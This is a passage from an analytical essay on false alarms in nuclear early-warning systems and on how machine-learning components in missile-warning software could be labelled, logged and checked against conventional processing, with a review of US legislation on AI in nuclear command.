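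The evidence for the Soviet alarm is much weaker than for the American ones. There appears to be no public Soviet equivalent of Brown's memos, and the popular account relies heavily on Petrov's own recollections. For example, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) draws on a 1999 Washington Post report. Ten such articles that agree may all rest on one witness. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2022) questions the popular claim that Petrov's decision averted a full-scale nuclear war. A report from the bunker would not have launched anything by itself, because Petrov's superiors would still have had to make their own decisions.

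The usual explanation is that the satellite saw sunlight reflecting off clouds. The Soviet designers had tried to avoid this problem by choosing orbits from which the satellites viewed the American missile fields at the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space (PBS, *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*). *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) attributed the alarm to sunlight from high clouds, but presented this as the writers' own analysis and partly as speculation. Later retellings state it as fact and add details. The AI Incident Database names the satellite as Cosmos 1382, and The Register (2013) reports that the computer should have filtered out such reflections but had the wrong parameters.

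Physics Today lists several reasons Petrov gave for judging the alarm false: a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, the satellite system was not trustworthy, and ground radar showed nothing. The radar could have detected real missiles only some minutes after launch, so the lack of radar detections could support his judgment only after that time.

None of these reasons required Petrov to know how Oko had processed the image. He knew that the system was new and had faults, but the alarm did not show him that a filter had failed to remove sunlight. The reliability rating did not show it either, presumably because the program computed the rating from the same misread data. His argument about numbers was sensible, but it was about American strategy and would have failed against a small attack or an accidental launch.

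If the account of the filter is right, Oko's error resembles one that a learned detector might make. The program reported a missile with high confidence when it processed a scene its designers had not prepared it for. Programmers reportedly rewrote the filter afterward, and because its rules were hand-written, they could look for the condition that had let the sunlight through. With a neural network, they would have had to retrain it and then test whether the weakness was gone. This advantage helped the engineers later but not Petrov during the alarm.

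Investigators later reprimanded Petrov over his logbook. Accounts describe the reprimand as unjust, and it may have been, but a missing log entry still matters when the only other record of an alarm is the memory of the person on duty.

### Two mistakes in air defence

Air-defence crews have made similar errors with less time to correct them. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed a fighter was descending towards the ship, but the ship's recordings later showed that the airliner had been climbing throughout. The order to fire came about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

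The Vincennes's combat system first labelled the airliner as track 4474. A nearby frigate had given the same aircraft the number 4131, and once the ships' systems correlated the two tracks, they kept 4131. The number 4474 then went to a distant American naval aircraft that was descending. Anyone on the Vincennes who still asked about 4474 would have received accurate data about the naval aircraft instead of the airliner.

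The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, did not treat this as a main cause. It found that the combat system had worked as designed and put most weight on stress, fixation on the task and the crew's unconscious distortion of the data to fit the attack they expected. It also examined a false military identification signal, which the ship probably picked up from an aircraft on the ground at the airport because an operator had not moved a setting to follow the airliner.

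Later analysts gave the reused number a much larger role. Their explanation accounts for a specific mistake, the report of a descent, which stress alone does not predict. But it holds only if crew members used the old number at the critical moment, and people who expected an attack might have misread the altitude anyway. Both causes could have contributed. In either case, the ship's own data included the correct altitude, and the crew could have corrected the mistake by checking again under number 4131.

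The Patriot air-defence system made a different kind of error during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when it mistook friendly aircraft for missiles. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile.

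The British board of inquiry named the classification criteria as one of several factors. Engineers had written them broadly enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world, instead of tailoring them to the threats Iraq posed. The board also cited the rules of engagement, the crew's training, the battery's poor links to other units and the probable failure of the Tornado's identification equipment. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

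In 2005, a US Defense Science Board task force also divided the responsibility among identification equipment that performed badly, batteries that lacked the wider air picture, and operating procedures that left too much to automation. Neither body concluded that better classification alone would have been enough. The Tornado case is discouraging for source attribution because the battery crew knew exactly which system had made the judgment, but had no reason to doubt it and no independent picture to compare it with.

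### What a call to the sensor site can expose

The people consulted in these cases could help only if they had information the error had not affected. The table shows where each error entered and whether its original sensor could have revealed it.

| Case | Where the error entered | Could the original sensor reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Hebo, October 1979 | The radar's interpretation of a real object | Not by confirming the detection |
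| NORAD, November 1979 | Computers that received the sensor data | Yes |
| California and Australia, March 1980 | A radar's computer and a satellite ground station | Only if staff knew about the test |
| NORAD, June 1980 | Equipment that sent out NORAD's messages | Yes |
| Oko, 1983 | Probably the processing of satellite images | Probably not, but radar could |
| Vincennes, 1988 | The crew's understanding of radar data | Yes |
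| Patriot, 2003 | Classification inside the battery | Not without information from elsewhere |

Suppose officers think an alarm has a 50% chance of being real, and that the satellite display would show missiles in 99% of real attacks. If false data entered after the sensors, as in 1979 and June 1980, the display would be blank in, say, 99% of false alarms. A blank display would then lower the probability of an attack to 1%. But if the false missiles came from a learned detector in the satellite's own processing, they would appear on the satellite display too. Officers who checked it would see missiles whether or not the attack was real, so the probability would stay at about 50%.

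The other clues from June 1980 would also disappear. A learned detector that mistook sunlight for a missile would send the same track to every command post, so their screens would agree. The track would probably move somewhat like a missile, because otherwise the tracker or any false-track filter would have removed it. A second station that used the same detector would probably repeat the mistake. Only a different kind of sensor, or someone able to examine the original image, could contradict the track.

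Blank sensor displays were strong evidence against an attack in 1979 and 1980 because a real attack would almost certainly have appeared on them. If a learned filter upstream removed real missiles from those displays, officers following the procedures that worked well in 1980 would dismiss a true warning from another source.

Warnings were hard to trace to their source even without machine learning. According to GAO, the 427M system had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions, and no officer on duty could have followed a warning through them. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) notes that nuclear forces have used rule-based automation for decades and warns that poor automation can make early warning more opaque to its users. That risk applies to hand-written rules as well as to neural networks.

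Podvig suggests that whether AI did some of the processing may matter less than the design of the network and the assumptions behind its procedures. The record largely supports him. Nobody in 1979 or 1980 needed to understand the software to reject its output, and an error from a learned model with fixed fitted values might have been easier to reproduce than the failure that Hartinger's team could not reproduce. But the officers of 1980 could check a processed result against sensor data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. Podvig asks what would have happened if a sophisticated algorithm had produced the display and NORAD could not explain how. In that case, a call to NORAD might not have resolved the question. Learned software makes the old problem worse mainly when it is used in the sensor processing that those checks depend on.

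## Ways to keep learned judgments identifiable

To question a learned component as officers questioned the false displays of 1979 and 1980, a warning centre needs a record of what the component did and, if possible, a result that does not depend on it. Fairly ordinary software could provide both. There appears to be no public test of such a design in missile warning, so the overheads below are estimates based on assumed data sizes and link speeds.

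### Labels that travel with a track

Each program that handles a track could attach a record to it giving the program's name, its version and whether it is learned. A false-track filter would also attach one to each track it lets through. When software merges two tracks, the new track would keep the records from both. Operators could then see which components had shaped a track, and fusion software could check whether two tracks came from the same satellite or detector before counting them as independent evidence.

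Someone has to decide what counts as learned, because engineers also tune conventional trackers on past data, and some detectors combine hand-written calculations with trained ones. In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Hruby and Miller (2021) point out that engineers can read a neural network's parameters but may be unable to establish why training produced them. This suggests a workable rule: a program counts as learned if training gave it any values that its engineers cannot individually explain.

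A central register could link each model version to its training data. Hruby and Miller warn that an enemy could plant misleading examples in that data and that people often discover this only after the system makes a mistake. With the register, staff could find every version trained on the bad examples and every warning those versions had affected.

Labels take up bandwidth. The 27 numbers that describe a track need 216 bytes, and eight programs adding a four-byte code each would increase this by 15%. The increase hardly matters on a fast link but could matter on the slower survivable one. At an assumed 2,400 bits a second, 200 tracks would take 144 seconds to send and their labels another 21. Stations could cut the time for labels to just over one second by sending a two-byte code for their whole software configuration with each track and distributing the key in advance. But a recipient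 with an outdated key would misread the code, and a station would need a new code whenever it changed a program.

### Keeping what the software rejected

A label cannot help with a track that the software has deleted. Instead of deleting rejected tracks, the filter could move them to a store, along with the score it gave each one and the filter's version. If it removed 80% of the 6,500 potential events that the Space Force reported each month, it would set aside about 5,200 a month. If each track had 100 updates and the store kept a 32-by-32-pixel patch with each update, a year of rejected tracks would take up about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

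Nobody would have to watch this store continuously. When an alert sounded, the software could fetch any suppressed tracks from the same area and show them to the operator. At 5,200 a month, the filter would suppress about one track every eight minutes worldwide, so in peacetime the operator would rarely have more than one to examine, though a large attack could produce far more.

The store would also let auditors look for real missiles among the rejected tracks, though they would have to check many of them. If they examined 3,000 and found no missiles, the rule of three would put the share of missiles below 0.1% at the 95% confidence level. But 0.1% of the 5,200 tracks rejected each month is about five, which equals the total number of real events implied by the official ratio. To show at the same confidence level that the filter discarded fewer than one missile a month, the auditors would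 have to check three months of rejected tracks and find none.

The correlator could save its second-best assignment in the same way. In the earlier example, where the chosen match had only a 53% chance of being correct, this would take a few extra bytes and show staff that two missiles might have each other's labels.

If a learned detector misses a missile, there is no track to keep, and only the original images can reveal the error. A sensor that produced one frame of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels every second would generate about 170 gigabytes a day. A ground station could easily store the last day or two of images if the satellite sent them down.

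### A parallel assessment by conventional software

A centre could run conventional software alongside the learned version and compare the results. The conventional software would have to start from the original images, because a conventional tracker that received its detections from a neural network would repeat the network's mistakes. Staff would see both results, and the commander would hear about a disagreement only if it affected the assessment.

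The 2011 architecture already had some of the equipment needed to run conventional software alongside a learned version. According to Hayes, two SBIRS ground sites could operate at once, one as prime and the other as backup, and both could release data. Both sites commonly operated during scheduled transfers. The prime site could run the learned version while the backup site ran the conventional software. But if the prime site failed, crews would have to switch to less familiar and perhaps less capable software just when they most needed a reliable backup.

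Conventional software may also be wrong more often. Suppose it misses 10% of the launches that the learned software finds. At the Missile Warning Center's recent rate of about 320 launches a month, the two would disagree about a real missile roughly once a day. If the learned software also produced five false tracks a month that the conventional software rejected, 32 of the 37 monthly disagreements, or 86%, would concern real missiles. An officer who dismissed a warning because the two disagreed would usually be making a mistake.

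The comparison would become less useful if nobody maintained the older conventional software. New satellites will have different sensors, and engineers would have to adapt the software to each of them and test it, even though the learned version handled most of the processing. A service that wanted to save money could easily neglect the fallback while still listing it as a safeguard.

### Recomputing the result without learned components

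Recomputing a conclusion without a learned component can show whether the conclusion depends on it. If the component supplies one of several likelihood ratios, as in the earlier fusion example, the software can set that ratio to 1 and multiply again, which takes almost no time.

A detector is harder to remove because there would be no track without it. The software has to substitute a conventional detector and run the later steps again on stored images. Those steps may not work well with the substitute. For example, a filter trained on tracks from a neural detector might give a poor score to a track from a conventional one only because it differs from the training tracks. Developers would need to test each substitution on past launches before anyone relied on it.

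The software could then compare the confidence level with and without all the learned components, and alert the commander only if the two levels differed. This would avoid labelling nearly every warning, but it would require a fixed definition of each level.

### One event through the combined design

Suppose a satellite records a faint heat source in an area where nobody has launched a missile before. Staff assume prior odds of 1 to 1,000 that such a track is real. "No confidence" means a probability below 20%, "medium" means 20% to 80%, and "high" means more than 80%.

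A learned detector finds the source in 41 of 60 frames, and a conventional detector finds it in 9. A learned filter passes the track, and a learned classifier assigns it a type. A conventional correlator matches it with a track from a second satellite. Four minutes after launch, the fused probability is 91%. The software repeats the calculation without the learned components and gets 2%. The commander's display then shows one line:

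> LAUNCH: HIGH CONFIDENCE. INFRARED ONLY. DEPENDS ON LEARNED SOFTWARE. RADAR IN 7 MIN.

An officer could read out the words about learned software in about two seconds. The line omits the 2% because a commander might take it as evidence against an attack, even though the conventional evidence has raised the probability twentyfold, from 0.1% to 2%. That evidence is still too weak to support a warning by itself.

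Staff in the warning centre can open the fuller record:

| Step | Component | Learned? | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Neural detector, version 14 | Yes | Source found in 41 of 60 frames |
| Parallel detection | Threshold detector, version 3 | No | Source found in 9 of 60 frames |
| Filtering | False-track filter, version 6 | Yes | Track passed; one nearby track suppressed 40 seconds earlier |
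| Typing | Missile classifier, version 9 | Yes | Long-range 62%, medium-range 35%, other 3% |
| Matching | Correlator, version 21 | No | Chosen match four times as likely as the next best |
| Training data | Register entry | | Detector and filter trained on the same simulated launches |
| Radar | Conventional processing | No | Object not yet in view; no cue sent |

The suppressed track might be a second missile. Recomputing the probability without the filter would not reveal this, because the fusion software never received the track. The operator can examine the track only because the filter saved it. If it looks real, the report should change from a single launch to multiple launches.

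The software can also show the staff the effect of removing each component separately. The last two columns of the next table assume that the radar would detect 95% of real missiles and wrongly confirm 0.5% of false tracks, and that its errors are independent of the satellites'. A radar detection therefore multiplies the odds that the track is a real missile by 190, and a failure to detect anything divides them by about 20.

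| Software used | Infrared only | Radar finds the object | Radar finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All components | 91% | 99.9% | 33% |
| Without the learned filter | 83% | 99.9% | 20% |
| Without the learned detector | 67% | 99.7% | 9% |
| Without either | 2% | 79% | 0.1% |

Removing the filter alone lowers the infrared result to 83%, and removing the detector alone lowers it to 67%. The filter and the detector respond to much the same features, so each partly compensates for the loss of the other. Testing only one removal at a time might therefore make the warning seem less dependent on learned software than it is. Engineers need to remove both to see how weak the remaining evidence is.

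As in the earlier fusion example, a component's credit depends on the order in which the components are removed. Removing the filter first divides the odds by 2, while removing it after the detector divides them by 100. A display that gave each component a percentage of the credit would hide this dependence.

Ten learned components have 1,024 possible combinations, and twenty have more than a million. Instead of testing every combination, the software could remove all twenty components together and then each one separately, which takes 21 recomputations. That would have caught the problem here, although with more components it might not show which pair was responsible. If there were too little time for this, the software could run only the test that removes all the learned components and leave the rest to investigators.

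If the radar finds the object, the assessment would be high with the learned components and medium without them, so the commander would have much less reason to worry about the software. If the radar finds nothing, the learned components still produce a probability of 33%, while the conventional evidence gives 0.1%. The record cannot settle that disagreement, but the director of the Missile Warning Center can use it to choose which stored images an operator should examine and to see that the detector and filter may share a fault from their training data.

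This design would not work for an end-to-end network, which has no separate filter or detector to replace. Its developers could leave out one sensor at random during training, so that the network learned to give usable results from infrared or radar alone. That would help an officer deal with a faulty radar. But both results would still come from learned software, and a result that did not would have to come from a separate system.

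### Certification and configuration control

Military procedures already include points at which officials could require these records. According to Hayes's account of the 2011 instruction, Strategic Command's J65 office certified satellite sensor data for use in both theater warning and ITW/AA. The Missile Warning Functional Manager's Office had to ensure that the system complied with a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction on its architecture, and it controlled changes through operations review boards and configuration control boards.

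These checks cover a system before it enters service or changes, and they do not by themselves create a record for each warning. A board could approve a new detector and file its test results without requiring the detector's version to appear in any message. It could also make a version label a condition of approval, which would be cheaper than adding one after dozens of programs were already exchanging data in a fixed format. It is not publicly known whether retraining a model counts as a change that a board must approve. If a product updates its models continuously, as the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants for its new fusion software, a board could not review every version and would have to set limits on what may change without its approval.

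The instruction also requires the parts of the network that must work throughout a nuclear war to have "predictable and graceful performance degradation". The requirement mainly concerns damage from attack, but learned software may have trouble meeting it. Hruby and Miller describe "brittle failure", in which a system fails catastrophically in a situation it was not trained for. Rule-based software fails in a similar way when nobody has written a rule for the situation. Hruby and Miller note that machine learning usually covers more conditions than rules do if it has enough data. A fallback is therefore useful mainly if it fails in different situations from the learned software.

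Theater stations had to rate their capability in each area by the worst of three criteria: sensor, processor and communications. A station that had switched off a suspect classifier could report this under "processor", so a warning about software might not need a new reporting system. A station could also disable its dissemination systems if a fault caused reporting errors, until somebody fixed it. With component labels and tested substitutes, the station might be able to switch off only the faulty program and keep sending warnings.

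### What US law requires

Congress addressed AI in nuclear forces in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. The text, archived in AGORA as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, opens with a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion. It describes AI as an opportunity to strengthen the security of early-warning networks, but calls for care to ensure that AI does not make critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

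The section then makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether through the functioning of weapons, the validation of communications from command authorities, or the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". None of these concerns how software produces the warning that a president receives before making that decision. A warning system could use unlabelled learned components at every stage and still appear to comply.

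Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, interprets it more broadly. Its *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* presents the section as allowing AI in early warning while maintaining human judgment over the use of nuclear weapons. The enacted text refers to the security of warning networks, which could mean little more than protecting them from hackers. It also requires human action in carrying out a decision, but a person could meet this requirement by turning a key without judging whether the warning was sound.

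The act for fiscal 2026 added more general oversight, including a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models, which the legal research organisation LawAI lists among the act's notable provisions. An assessment could establish how often a missile classifier is wrong. Officers would need to know this to interpret a label, but they could not learn from the assessment whether the classifier had contributed to the warning on their screen.

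In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the fiscal 2027 act with stronger rules, including a ban on AI making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), military AI and autonomous weapons would also have to provide adequate monitoring data to the people controlling them and keep records of target selection data and logic. A new repository would record system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) adds that the draft would bar lethal force by AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already uses that phrase, but the Arms Control Association notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

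If the repository covered warning software, it would fill a gap like the one at NORAD before 1980, when nobody kept records of false messages from NORAD's own equipment. But the draft is mainly about weapons, and a record of why one system selected a target would not show how another detected a missile. The Pentagon's testing office, which would have to check that the systems work as expected, also faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. Congress could change the provisions, since the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill on 8 December 2026.

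Senator Adam Schiff's separate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), comes closer to source attribution. It would require weapon systems to give operators real-time or near-real-time feedback on the "quality and sufficiency of the data inputs relied upon". Their displays would have to distinguish human actions from system actions, and cleared staff would have to be able to audit the technologies and data sources. The bill covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to support decisions on the use of force. It might therefore cover a missile-defence system, but probably not a network that only warns people.

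### Keeping a human in the decision and showing what was learned

Most of these rules try to ensure that a person makes or carries out the decision to use force. A duty to show that person which inputs came from machine learning would be a separate requirement. A president who ordered a launch after a warning from unlabelled machine-learning software would still satisfy a rule that only humans may decide. Conversely, a fully automatic launch system could record every component and version and still leave people out of the decision.

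| Rule or proposal | Human role | Record or information required | Must it show which warning inputs were learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 warning instruction | Commanders assess attacks | Message journal and event details | No such duty in the released text |
| Section 1638 | People carry out the president's nuclear decisions | None | No |
| Senate committee draft, fiscal 2027 | AI may not decide on a nuclear launch | Monitoring data; target selection data and logic | No such duty in the Arms Control Association's account |
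| Schiff's bill | A commander controls the use of force | Decision logic; feedback on data quality | No, and warning systems are probably outside its scope |
| Defense Innovation Unit's fusion request | People supervise automated processes | Reasoning, confidence and data provenance | Perhaps, depending on how "provenance" is interpreted |

A short rule could close most of this gap by requiring every warning message to identify the software configuration that produced it, and requiring the warning centre to know whether its conclusion would change without the learned components. Officials could add this rule to the existing certification process without waiting for Congress. The details would probably have to remain secret, because an enemy could use a list of components and their weaknesses to plan an attack or imitate a false alarm.

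### Arguments for wider use and tighter limits

Military supporters of AI emphasise speed and the amount of data. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by its director, Daryl Kimball, quotes two heads of Strategic Command. In October 2024, one said that advanced AI and data analysis "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". In March 2026, the other called AI and machine learning "integral" to the command's mission because they help people interpret vast streams of data. Neither quotation mentions tracing a conclusion to its source, but the Pentagon's request for fusion software does, so it is possible to support wider use of AI and still demand records.

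These remarks are also weak evidence about missile warning, because Strategic Command does much besides warning and the Missile Warning Center now works for Space Command. Scharre and Depp (2026) judge in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that integrating AI into nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some progress continues in areas such as cybersecurity. Both accounts can be right if the command uses AI widely for analysis but more cautiously in systems that support a launch decision.

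Kimball argues that AI will probably increase the risk of miscalculation because people will lose effective control over nuclear decisions. Faster processing may be attractive, but the higher tempo could undermine human oversight of the decisions and the plans behind them. Labeling learned judgments would not solve this problem. If learned software produced a warning 30 seconds earlier, officers could use those seconds to check it only if their procedures reserved the time for checking instead of moving every later step forward. Some members of Congress want limits on more than launch decisions. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill that would also ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the Senate committee did not adopt it.

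Hruby and Miller take a position between these views. They consider AI relatively low-risk for decision support and for making communications more reliable, but oppose its use for automatic retaliation. They call the difficulty of explaining machine-learning results a "serious flaw", especially when leaders rely on those results for high-consequence decisions. They recommend research on fail-safe methods, published openly where security permits. A removal test would address part of their concern by showing whether the warning would remain if the network were wrong, though it cannot explain why a network mistook a cloud for a missile.

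Other governments would have to adopt such measures themselves. In November 2024, China and the United States publicly agreed that humans must maintain control of nuclear weapons, which Scharre and Depp call a valuable first step. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements should turn that principle into operational safeguards. Hayes proposes that nuclear-armed states share their early-warning procedures. A state could describe its rules for labels and fallback software without revealing its models or sensor data. Its rivals could not easily verify the description, but they could ask what its officers would do if the learned and conventional assessments disagreed.
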